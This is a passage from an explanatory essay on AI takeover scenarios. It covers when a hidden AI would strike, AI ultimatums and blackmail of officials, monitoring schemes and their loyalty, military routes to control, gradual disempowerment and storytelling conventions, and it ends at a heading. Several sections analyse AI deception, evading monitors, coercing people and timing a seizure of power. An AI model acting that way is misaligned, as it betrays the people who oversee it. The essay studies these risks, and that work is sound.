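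The model leaves out the possibility of never striking. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that classic accounts of AI risk depend heavily on the AI being able to take over very easily and in many different ways. If takeover is difficult, the AI has to weigh a gamble against what it could get by cooperating. The best plan in the first example succeeds 51% of the time. If honest cooperation would safely give the AI something worth 60% as much to it as victory, it would do better not to start plotting. Whether a misaligned AI would value anything people were prepared to offer depends on its aims.

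### When an AI would have to speak

Hiding is useful only if the AI can get what it needs without revealing that it is an opponent. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking something by force and making someone hand it over. Force often works best on people who don't know it is coming, but a threat works only if its target hears it and believes that obeying will prevent the harm.

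*Dr. Strangelove* (1964) satirizes this point. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a device that will automatically destroy life on Earth after a nuclear attack. The device should deter attacks, but the Soviet leader planned to announce it the following week, and an American bomber is already on its way.

Colossus can destroy cities, but when it takes control it has no robots and can't build anything. It needs engineers to keep its communications open and governments to carry out its orders, so it must speak to them. An ultimatum only needs to reach the people who can comply with it, so Colossus sent its first one to the two governments and not to the public. AI 2027 suggests that Agent-5 might blackmail a stubborn official, and only that official would need to hear the threat. A government could therefore obey an AI's threats for some time before its citizens learned of them.

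An AI might also have to communicate with its allies, as the scattered robots in *R.U.R.* do with their leaflets, and people may discover the messages. Sable avoids this risk because its copies already share a plan when customers switch them on.

An AI that declares itself tells people who their enemy is and gives them a reason to look for a way out, so it has to be confident that they can't disarm it while they pretend to obey. Colossus could take that risk because it was watching the engineers who tried to disarm it, and it had little trust to lose because the governments were already suspicious of it. An AI that people still trusted would usually do better to ask for what it wanted. Agent-5 gets drones and factories by recommending them, and generals who would have resisted an ultimatum are grateful for the advice.

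An ultimatum makes most sense for an AI that people don't trust and that controls something dangerous they can't take away, but that still needs their help. Few expert scenarios put an AI in that position for long.

### What the argument assumes

Waiting makes sense only for an AI with lasting aims. An AI that cares only about finishing today's task has no use for power in three years, and will cheat or break into a system today if that helps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to fool the automatic scoring of a test. Nobody knows whether training will produce lasting aims. AI 2027 assumes an intermediate case, in which single copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down but the collection as a whole tries to preserve itself, much as a company does. The scenario describes this assumption as very uncertain.

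The AI also has to judge its own strength correctly. It can't practise conquering a planet, and people may have defences it doesn't know about. Suppose that in period 1 of the illustrative model, the AI wrongly believes that its chance of winning is already 70% and will hardly grow. It would attack, and would lose three times out of four. An AI that underestimated its strength would wait too long and risk discovery. Bostrom's version requires the AI to be roughly right about its strength, although a very intelligent system would presumably make fewer such mistakes, or at least know how uncertain it was.

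A third assumption is that the AI can hide. *Treacherous Turn* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. His objection led to a rival to the treacherous turn called the "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad values reveals them through clumsy misbehaviour before it has learned to deceive anyone.

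*Will there be warning shots?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, accepts that weaker AIs may cause alarming incidents but says that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots". Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the weaker AIs' misdeeds would be proportionate to the danger, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Their view is compatible with a sequence in which an early AI gives itself away, its developers train out the visible fault, and a later AI is better at hiding. This happens in AI 2027, where quick fixes make the warning signs disappear but leave Agent-4's aims unchanged.

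Goertzel's objection is strongest when the AI must hide from people who are watching closely. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast AI models could continuously read a more powerful system's memory, outputs and messages for signs of malice, and that researchers could stop if the system began thinking in a new way they couldn't read. A deceptive AI would then have to fool many monitors for years, and a single lapse might expose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep the monitors loyal either.

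### From dependence to military force

Even an AI that hides perfectly has to take control eventually, and critics have begun to question how it would. They are responding to a view recently expressed by Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra describes how a group of AI agents might take over the company that made them before taking over anything else.

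The agents first set up a hidden operation on the company's computers. They weaken the security systems that might find it and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the group gains control of the company's operations and the design of future systems. By that time, Cotra writes, governments and militaries "may fully depend on these systems", and the group could seize what she calls hard power. Cotra expects AI to be capable of the first step within about six months of the August post. She presents the rest as plausible and gives no date for it.

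The main premise of this account is that people will depend on AI, for reasons Cotra explains in *Could a company overpower nations*. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will need AI to protect them from AI. Programmers already need it to find and fix software flaws as fast as other people's AI can discover them. Eventually every country's armed forces would rely on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run forces. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against the two governments, even if their goals differed.

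Jake Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, replied that this last step is far harder than it sounds. Steckler, who once commanded a company in the US military, sees three ways for an AI to get hard power. It could take control of human weapons, build its own, or make armed forces stand down through threats, extortion or persuasion. Skynet takes the first route and Colossus the third. AI 2027 mixes the first and second, since humans let the AI build new weapons for them.

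The first route fails at present because most military equipment needs people. The United States has more than two million troops at bases in about 80 countries and territories, and their aircraft, ships and tanks mostly have human crews, physical guards and no internet connection. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots, use narrow software instead of general-purpose models, and need someone to launch them.

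Scenario writers usually expect competition with China to quickly change this. Steckler thinks they underestimate how slowly armed forces change, even when better tools exist. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the computers that coordinated the country's nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. He accepts that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but argues that it would have to overcome them all while the world grew more alert to the danger.

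Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Steckler yet, but earlier writing offers several answers. AI 2027 also treats military procurement as slow, with the Pentagon adopting AI only gradually in 2026. That changes later in the scenario, once superhuman AI designs the weapons, runs the factories and convinces each side that the other is ahead. Horses and floppy disks are weak evidence about that later period, because generals in 1940 had no superhuman AI to advise them, though they are better evidence about the next few years.

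Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs wouldn't need to be much cleverer than people, because they could come to outnumber us and have more resources. Numbers would help less than they might seem to, because a hundred million copies of a program still can't fly a helicopter that isn't connected to a computer network. The AIs would first have to acquire factories or human helpers, which is Steckler's second route.

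MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* objects that optimists about AI and critical infrastructure often construct plausible stories in which things go well. It asks readers to "play the video forward" from the world as it is instead. Steckler could say that he has done this and found a very slow bureaucracy. Cotra could reply that she also sees AI companies giving their systems more and more of the work. An AI company can hand over its operations in months, and the two mainly disagree about whether an army would follow.

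An AI might also avoid fighting armies. In both AI 2027 and the Sable story, most of the victims die of disease, which tanks can't stop. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that biological doom is "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes", because the defenders would have powerful AI too. He wants individuals to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that humanity in the race ending never works out how to make AI loyal to anyone. If that is so, the AI meant to defend people would be on the attacker's side. Buterin's objection therefore works only if some people have AI they can trust before the attack.

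### Would a harder seizure be easier to see?

The timing model suggests that, if Steckler is right, whether people get more warning depends on what makes the seizure hard. Suppose stronger armies halve the AI's chance of winning in every period. Its best time to strike is still period 3, because waiting improves its chances in the same proportion as before. The AI is more likely to lose, or to decide against trying, but people get no earlier warning.

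Now suppose the AI needs two periods of preparation to gain what it used to gain in one. It should then wait until period 6. The chance that people catch it before it strikes rises from 27% to 47%, and its chance of winning falls from 51% to about 37%. Most of Steckler's obstacles slow preparation in this way. Replacing a military's equipment takes decades at the usual pace, which gives a plot many opportunities to go wrong.

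A longer preparation helps people stop a takeover only if they can recognise what the AI is preparing for. Weapons factories are hard to hide, but in AI 2027 nobody tries to hide them, because both governments asked for them. Investigators would need evidence of what the AI intended, which pictures of the factories wouldn't provide.

An AI could also come into the open because it can't defeat armed forces. It may have to frighten them into standing down, which requires telling their commanders what it will do if they don't. Steckler's third route therefore alerts someone almost by definition, though perhaps only a few leaders who have reasons to keep quiet.

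An AI that found both force and threats too risky could instead leave armies alone and governments in office, remain useful, and gain influence as people gave it more to do. Mowshowitz describes the Sable story as an "engineered" version of gradual disempowerment, and expects that people would probably disempower themselves in much the same way even without an AI like Sable arranging it.

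## How control could be lost without an attack

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential early account of how people could lose control with nobody plotting against them. He expected a slow failure that might be followed by a sudden one. He thought the stereotype of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else, was probably wrong.

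### Getting what you can measure

Gradual loss of control starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. For example, a city wants less crime, but reported crimes are easier to count than prevented ones. An AI that learns by trial and error needs a score for each attempt, so the city trains its policing system to reduce the number of reported crimes. The system may learn to do this by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and it gets the same score either way.

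Organisations without AI already make the mistake of pursuing a measure instead of the goal it stands for. Christiano worried that machine learning would make this problem much worse by trying out huge numbers of strategies. In his scenario, companies would raise their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would own more and more on paper, while their advisers misled them about how much influence this gave them. For a while people would notice the worst cases and choose better measures. Eventually the economy would become too complicated for them to do this without AI, and the AI they used would also need a measure to pursue.

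Christiano expected many people to have a vague sense that something had gone wrong, and perhaps to support populist movements whose reforms mostly failed to address the cause. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Experts would disagree in good faith about whether things were going badly, because people would be getting richer for a while and the forces taking control away from humans would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. There might never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure.

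The sudden failure involves AI systems that try to gain influence. Training could produce them by accident, because a system seeking influence has good reason to do its work well and would therefore score highly. Such systems would make themselves useful throughout the economy. Occasionally one would fail alarmingly, as when an automated company takes money and disappears. People would broadly understand the danger but might not pay for an expensive solution without a clear warning. If they were good at catching small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

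At some point society would depend on these systems so heavily that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then start a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems would no longer gain anything by behaving well. The destruction would be obvious, but by then people couldn't correct the mistake. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that no single AI has to plan it. Many separate systems could stop cooperating at about the same time because their circumstances had changed in the same way.

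Christiano also thought control could be lost without a visible catastrophe. In this scenario, military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same machines.

### Why institutions serve people

Christiano's account relies on AI that pursues the wrong things. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control through small improvements in AI, even without a sudden takeover. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of its authors, said on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if every AI faithfully served the person or group operating it.

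They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because these systems needed people to function. If AI can fill people's roles better and more cheaply, that reason disappears.

Companies pay wages because they need workers, and this need also gives someone a reason to train people. Competition would force even companies that liked human workers to replace them with machines. Once machines were better at surgery, a hospital that let a human operate would seem irresponsible. Economists often object that there will always be some work worth paying a person to do. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but thinks that employing people could become more trouble than it is worth. Similarly, employers don't hire twelve-year-olds for important jobs, even at a dollar an hour, and the law also forbids it.

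*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people would probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they competed with AI directly. If the humans in those teams leave too much judgement to their assistants, the work may stop reflecting what those humans value. The teams could still win because they are faster, and important work would then drift away from human values even though a person was nominally responsible for all of it.

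States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In Duvenaud's view, Western governments have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve economic growth. A government whose economy could grow without its citizens would have less reason to educate them or listen to them.

Culture is the hardest of the three to describe precisely. Customs and beliefs have needed people to hold them and pass them on, so those that badly harmed their believers tended to die out. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other without people, so an idea could spread among them even if it was bad for people.

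### A government that no longer needs its citizens

In one hypothetical case, a democracy gets much of its revenue from taxes on wages. Its companies replace most of their staff with AI because their competitors are doing the same. Wages fall and profits rise, so the government taxes the profits instead. Revenue grows, and the government pays everyone a basic income. Many of the people who lost their jobs are better off than before.

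The government's incentives have changed, however. A new school used to pay for itself eventually, through the taxes of the people it educated, but a data centre now brings in more. A general strike would stop very little. The government also uses AI in its tax offices, courts and police force, where AI is faster and makes fewer mistakes than people. The government therefore depends less on officials and police officers, who could have refused unjust orders.

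Citizens still have the vote and a lot of free time. Duvenaud expects many people in this position to become something like full-time activists, since the only way left to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. Politics would become less stable, and governments would have a reason to weaken the public's influence. In the imagined country, the government lets citizens use only AI systems that refuse to help them organise against it.

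By now AI also produces most of what people watch and read. More people come to believe that humans are too unreliable for important decisions, partly because this is becoming true. Voters accept a law that lets fully AI-run companies own property, and another that requires officials to follow AI recommendations unless they can justify an exception. Humans then control less of the economy, which gives the government even less reason to consult them.

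In a scenario of gradual loss of control, elections still take place and ministers still sign laws, most of which they no longer understand. Reversing course would make the country poorer and weaker than its neighbours. As people lose control of the economy, the state becomes less responsive to them. The state then controls which AI they can use, and the resulting culture makes further loss of control over the economy acceptable.

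The story makes each step look more certain than it is. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, so a government with another source of money doesn't necessarily stop serving its citizens. But Norway still taxes people heavily and needs them to staff its companies, ministries and army. No country has yet had a government that needs its people for almost nothing, so we don't know how one would treat them.

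In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit complains that critics keep moving the solution from one institution to another. They say that the state will redistribute wealth if jobs disappear, that culture and democracy will restrain the state if it stops looking after people, and that markets or governments will repair the culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but each relies on an institution that is also coming to need people less.

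In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI-assisted coups, doubts that the three institutions would necessarily decline together. He argues that people would still own the companies and the AI even if nobody earned a wage. They could use that wealth to get the culture and politics they wanted, so the same feedback could keep all three working for them. The feedback makes things worse only if something first weakens people's position.

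Davidson thinks it much more likely that a few owners and officials would end up with most of the power than that everyone would lose it. If AI does what its operators want, it is hard to see why the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies would let themselves lose control. They could ask a truthful AI where things were heading, and they would be few enough to make a deal. Rule by a small group of humans would not be an AI takeover, but the citizens of the imagined country might not be able to tell which had happened.

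Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that wealth depends on a state willing to enforce property rights, and that formal power can become power in name only. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no real say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Another co-author doubted that leaders would cooperate, since some might be content with being rich and powerful for a century and let their AI do anything afterwards.

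Not all proponents of the gradual scenario expect the decline to stay gradual. Duvenaud thinks it is most likely that people will slowly lose influence until much of the military is automated, and that a coup or something equally fast will follow.

### Many small harms and one trigger

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), classifies existential risks by how their causes build up. These are risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In a *decisive* risk, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, enormous event. In an *accumulative* risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

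The distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes is separate from the one between open and hidden takeovers. A superintelligence that plotted in secret for years would still be the single cause of a decisive catastrophe, just as Skynet would. The harms that build up to an accumulative catastrophe can each be visible.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040, and most of its harms would make the news. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one. She calls this combination the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation,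 insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots begin. Years of fake news have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes as conditions change. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

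This scenario does contain an attack, but a healthier society might have survived it. The attack needn't come from an AI with its own aims. Kasirzadeh describes a collapse, which would be an AI takeover only if AI systems ended up in control of what remained, and her scenario doesn't require that. The scenario still shows how people could be aware of each problem separately and miss their combined effect.

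One objection is that humanity has survived and recovered from earlier collapses of civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered.

### Why people might not recognise it

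The citizens of the imagined democracy gained something at almost every step, including a basic income, quicker courts and better surgery. Anyone who opposed one of these changes would have had to argue against a visible benefit because of a loss that might come decades later and that no single change would cause.

A gradual loss of control would also have no obvious date. Queen Anne refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament in 1708, and no British monarch has refused one since. Nobody at the time could have known that this was the last refusal. The power was never formally abolished, but it became unusable after years of disuse.

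The history of monarchy also supports the opposite view. A reader of Davidson's post objected to Kulveit's comparison with kings because kings lost so much of their power through bloodshed. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, and James II was overthrown. Later monarchs gave up much of the rest peacefully, having seen what could happen if they didn't. On this reading, rulers give up power peacefully only after an earlier ruler has lost a violent fight.

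Changes in culture may be especially hard to recognise. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper, argues that people can in principle notice that they are losing economic or political power, but that they would judge a cultural loss using preferences that culture itself shapes. If AI gradually changed what people thought was worth protecting, they would feel that they had changed their own minds, and would have no reason to resist as voters or consumers.

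That argument is difficult to test. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and a society that came to prefer AI judges might have learned that they were fairer. If contentment counts as a symptom of disempowerment, it is hard to say what evidence could show that people had not been disempowered.

Better measurement might help, but researchers haven't agreed on what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could lose control in steps too subtle for anyone to detect until human authority has gone. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even within the military, and suggests that researchers might then detect it early through forecasting methods or long-term studies. Kasirzadeh also treats the warning signs of an approaching collapse as an open question.

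The public might lose control even if it recognised the problem before the point of no return. Duvenaud thinks everyone could see a bad outcome coming, with good advice from AI, and still fail to work together to prevent it. He compares this to the approach of a world war, when people can see the danger but their attempts to avoid it make things worse.

Davidson is more hopeful because the process would be slow. A sudden takeover may be obvious only when it is too late, but people could study a gradual one as it happened and respond better than they could today. They would have a very strong incentive to do so if everyone stood to lose. This seems right when people agree that there is a problem. The extra time helps less if they are arguing about whether anything is wrong, as Christiano expects, or if each country is waiting for its rivals to slow down first.

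### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks these scenarios leave out society's response. Jedlička concentrates on the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. Both describe feedback that makes each problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down, such as angry people organising to stop it.

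People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data and union campaigns for limits on AI. The workers at risk now include highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

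Jedlička imagines politics splitting into two camps, "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. Their conflict could lead to strict laws, a revolution or a government crackdown, and the result would vary between countries. The European Union, for example, might use its welfare systems to soften job losses. He therefore thinks a worldwide slide in one direction is unlikely.

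The upheaval could even come before the technology, because people who expect AI to transform everything might act early enough to change what happens. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", to distinguish it from the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. A bank can fail in a similar way when customers believe it will and withdraw their money, even if it was not in trouble. A widely believed prediction of disempowerment could also help to prevent disempowerment.

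The criticism is somewhat unfair. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots and wars, though they come late and only make things worse, and she allows for temporary recoveries. Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider a revolt, which they expect AI-assisted security forces to contain. But he is right that none of these accounts explains in much detail when resistance would fail or might succeed.

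Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues appear to have answered Jedlička directly. The interview with Duvenaud, from seven months earlier, contains a partial answer. He also expects constant activism and unstable politics, but he thinks this instability would give governments a motive to take power away from their citizens, so conflict could speed up the process that Jedlička expects it to interrupt.

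The disagreement depends largely on whether people would still have any leverage. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Workers later won better conditions largely through unions and the vote, when factories and armies needed them. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI use in 2023 after a long strike, which worked because the studios still needed scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such strikes can succeed now but will become less effective as AI improves. Resistance would then have to come early, while the benefits were still growing and the harm was still easy to dispute.

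Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt breaks out without warning, and that suppressing a revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

| Account | What people would notice | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, slow failure | Growing wealth and a vague sense that something is wrong | Badly aimed reforms, and no agreed moment of failure |
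| Kulveit and colleagues | Lost jobs, and institutions that respond less to them | Competition continues even if many people object |
| Kasirzadeh | Many separate crises, then a huge blackout | Society is too weak to recover |
| Davidson | Power and wealth concentrating in a few hands | People have time to understand the problem and respond |
| Jedlička | Strikes, protests and rival political movements | The process may stop, reverse or differ between countries |

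All of these accounts expect people to notice something, but people may protest without recognising that they are losing control. A crowd outside a data centre might be angry about electricity prices or lost jobs and have no view on who will control the future. Jedlička points out that the political effect of lay-offs depends less on whether AI caused them than on whom the public blames. If people blamed immigrants or a rival party, even years of unrest might not affect the spread of AI. But if they blamed AI companies, they might force a government to restrict the technology, and so prevent a takeover that most of them never suspected was under way.

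## Why storytellers prefer a visible turning point

Writers who stage an open attack often know that a takeover could be quieter. James Cameron, who directed and co-wrote the first two *Terminator* films, said on a podcast in December 2022 that an AI could already have taken over without anyone knowing, according to Seibold's *Director James Cameron Believes The Events In The Terminator Could Happen*.

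The open break may be so popular anyway for four reasons: plots need a moment of discovery, films need something to show, writers borrow from older stories, and studios repeat what has sold. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations on a large sample of stories. Stories without an open break offer a rough test, because their writers have to find something else to serve its purpose.

### A moment of discovery

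Aristotle's *Poetics* describes two kinds of event that give a tragedy much of its power: a reversal, in which events turn in the opposite direction, and a recognition, in which someone passes from ignorance to knowledge. Aristotle thought they worked best together, as in the story of Oedipus, a king who has killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. A messenger comes to calm his fears about his mother but makes them worse by revealing who Oedipus is.

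An ultimatum also combines reversal and recognition. When Colossus fires its first missile, officials learn what they have built and lose control of it in the same scene. When a takeover begins in secret, recognition may come years after the reversal. A gradual loss of control may have no clear moment of reversal or recognition.

A gradual loss of control also lacks a person to recognise. Aristotle preferred recognitions between people because they produce love or hate, which a labour market is unlikely to provoke. He also wanted a plot short enough for an audience to remember, and compared an overlong one to an animal a thousand miles long, which nobody could see all at once. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could involve millions of separate decisions.

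But this account doesn't require characters to learn the truth in time. Oedipus learns it years after the killing and the marriage, when he can't undo either. A story about an AI takeover could be a good tragedy on the same pattern. Thrillers and adventure stories do need an early discovery, because their heroes have to act on it.

| Work | Why there is no early open break | Who finds out, and when | Whom the heroes fight |
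|---|---|---|---|
| *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956) | Aliens replace people one by one with copies | A doctor, while the copies control little beyond his town | The copies |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Machines have already won and keep people in a simulated world | A programmer, long after the defeat | The machines |
| *WALL-E* (2008) | People on a spaceship have let machines do everything for centuries | The captain, late in the film | The autopilot |
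| "The Machine Stops" | People depend on a Machine that nobody understands | Nearly everyone, when it fails | Nobody |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Machines quietly ease their opponents out of influence | Two people, too late to change it | Nobody |

All five stories have a scene of discovery, though in two of them it comes too late to help. This fits Aristotle's account better than it fits the idea that heroes must always have time to act. *The Matrix* shows that heroes can still have plenty to do after their opponent has won, but only because the victory is incomplete. Some people live outside the simulation, and one of them turns out to be able to beat the machines.

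All three films have an enemy, even where the premise doesn't need one. In *WALL-E*, the passengers became helpless through centuries of comfort, without anyone having to plot it, yet the climax is a fight between the captain and the autopilot. The five works suggest that a popular film can do without an open attack more easily than without an opponent, though they can't establish a rule because they were picked for being unusual.

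A hidden threat can create suspense in a thriller if the audience knows about it. Cameron used this in *Terminator 2*. In *James Cameron Terminator 2*, an interview with the screenwriting teacher Syd Field, he says the sequel had to be about "someone who encountered something nobody else believes", and compares it to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Sarah Connor is in a psychiatric hospital, but Cameron could rely on the audience to know that the Terminator was real. A plot like this needs at least one person who knows the truth early, and in the Sable story nobody outside the AI does.

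### What a camera can show

Aristotle considered spectacle the least artistic part of tragedy and thought it depended more on the stage machinist than the poet. Susan Sontag took it more seriously in "The Imagination of Disaster" (1965), an essay on the science fiction films of the 1950s and early 1960s. She thought these films were about disaster more than science, and that part of their appeal was the pleasure of watching things get destroyed.

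Sontag wrote that people lived under the threat of both "unremitting banality and inconceivable terror", in a passage quoted by Slate (2013). She argued that science fiction let people escape the banality into dangers with "last-minute happy endings", and made the terror easier to bear. Gradual loss of control is mostly banal, because it consists of purchases, job losses and changes to the law. A last-minute happy ending also needs a threat that people recognise while they can still defeat it.

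The typical plot she describes begins with one witness whom nobody believes. Then a great act of destruction convinces everyone, and scientists and soldiers meet to plan a response. The destruction ends the argument about whether the threat exists. Without it, that argument would be slow and hard to film.

Sontag thought films could give audiences a direct experience of destruction that novels couldn't. If that explains the convention, open attacks should be more common on screen than in print. The few exceptions above are consistent with this, since the two stories without a fight are both prose. *R.U.R.* doesn't fit, because Čapek wrote an uprising even though no theatre in 1921 could stage the massacre of humanity. The audience learns about most of it from newspapers and leaflets.

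*The Terminator* doesn't fit very well either. Cameron told Field that he expected to raise only $3 million or $4 million, while a film set entirely in the future could have cost $30 million. He therefore set the story in present-day Los Angeles and showed the war in glimpses. He started from the idea that someone's actions now would determine the future, and looked for "the most extreme example", which was a world destroyed by nuclear war. He seems to have chosen the war because it raised the stakes, knowing he could afford to show very little of it.

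Spectacle also changed the film through its casting. Cameron says in BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream* that he first imagined the Terminator as an infiltrator, "physically nondescript and not memorable". Then he cast Arnold Schwarzenegger, whose presence was so strong that the film's focus shifted towards the machine. It is one of the few documented cases of a hidden threat becoming a visible one during production.

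Digital effects later made destruction easier to film. *The Aesthetics of Destruction in Contemporary Science Fiction Cinema* (Warton, 2014) describes a surge of films centred on destruction since these effects became widespread. But the same technology could also make disguise spectacular. The liquid-metal robot in *Terminator 2* spends much of the film imitating people, including a police officer, and audiences loved watching it change shape.

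In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon asks why gradual harm is so hard to dramatise. He defines slow violence as destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, such as toxic pollution or the long aftermath of a war, and that people typically don't regard as violence. Burning towers and tsunamis grip an audience immediately, while slow disasters spread their casualties over decades and "star nobody". He argues that this lack of drama also weakens the political response, because news organisations and governments concentrate on what seems urgent.

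Nixon supports his case with examples and close reading, not measurements of what audiences will watch. He also thinks good storytellers can overcome the difficulty, and he describes several who have in Nieman Storyboard's *Slow violence and environmental storytelling*. One is Josh Fox, whose documentary *Gasland* is about how gas drilling contaminates groundwater, a process that takes years and happens underground. Fox has people hold a cigarette lighter to their kitchen taps, and the water catches fire.

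In another of Nixon's examples, the Kenyan environmentalist Wangari Maathai compares losing topsoil to losing territory to an invading enemy. She points out that a country being invaded would mobilise its army. Maathai made a gradual loss feel urgent by describing it as an open attack, as many AI stories do.

Gradual loss of control may be harder to film than pollution, because many of the people losing control would be comfortable, but it can be shown. Christiano's generals, who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it, would make a strong scene. *WALL-E* conveys centuries of decline in a few seconds with a row of portraits of the ship's captains, in which each is fatter than the last and the autopilot looms closer behind him. The film still needed a plot, which suggests that finding an image is easier than finding a story.

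### Borrowed stories

Čapek's word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, and his play follows the pattern of a slave revolt. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature says he declared "everlasting war against the species" after people repeatedly attacked and rejected him. H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) supplied images of war machines, fleeing crowds and useless artillery. Writers describing a conflict with intelligent machines could draw on all these works before anyone had built a computer.

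Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls the robot uprising in popular films a variation on the golem, a clay figure brought to life in Jewish legend. Eden contrasts these films with the work of researchers, who mostly worry about AI that is indifferent to people. The contrast is useful, but an AI's motive doesn't settle whether it attacks openly, since a malicious AI could hide for years and an indifferent one could attack openly if people were in its way. Still, an AI with a grudge has a reason to announce it, as Frankenstein's creature does.

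The influence of nuclear war is easier to document, because Cameron has described it himself. He told the BFI that in the early 1980s a nuclear exchange seemed to him "very possible, even likely", and that people carrying on as usual seemed delusional. The idea for the Terminator came from a fever dream he had in Rome in 1981, in which a chrome skeleton emerged from a fire. His fear of nuclear war shaped the future that the Terminator comes from in the film.

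That fear was widespread. According to *Nuclear Holocausts* (Brians, 2016), Americans accepted soon after Hiroshima that atomic bombs might "destroy the world", although very few existed at the time. Brians writes that fatalism was a common response and that people often said they hoped to be at ground zero. A nuclear war begins on a particular day with explosions that nobody can overlook, so a writer who includes one in an AI takeover also gives the takeover an obvious date.

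*Terminator 2* is subtitled *Judgment Day*, after the Christian belief that God will judge everyone at the end of the world. The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for unveiling, and in many versions of the belief everyone learns the truth at once. The film scholar Robert Torry (1991) also found religious hopes in 1950s science fiction, arguing that some films treated the threat of nuclear destruction as a chance to fulfil an old American promise of a better age.

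These parallels are mostly interpretation. A critic can find an older version of almost any story, but that doesn't prove the writer had it in mind. Older stories also contain plenty of hidden threats. The Greeks enter Troy inside a gift, and vampires pass as charming guests. St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians warns that destruction will come suddenly, when people are saying "peace and safety", which resembles the dark ending of AI 2027. The influence of older stories can explain why an AI attack so often looks like a nuclear war or a slave revolt, but not why writers borrowed those stories more often than the Trojan Horse.

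### Repeating what sold

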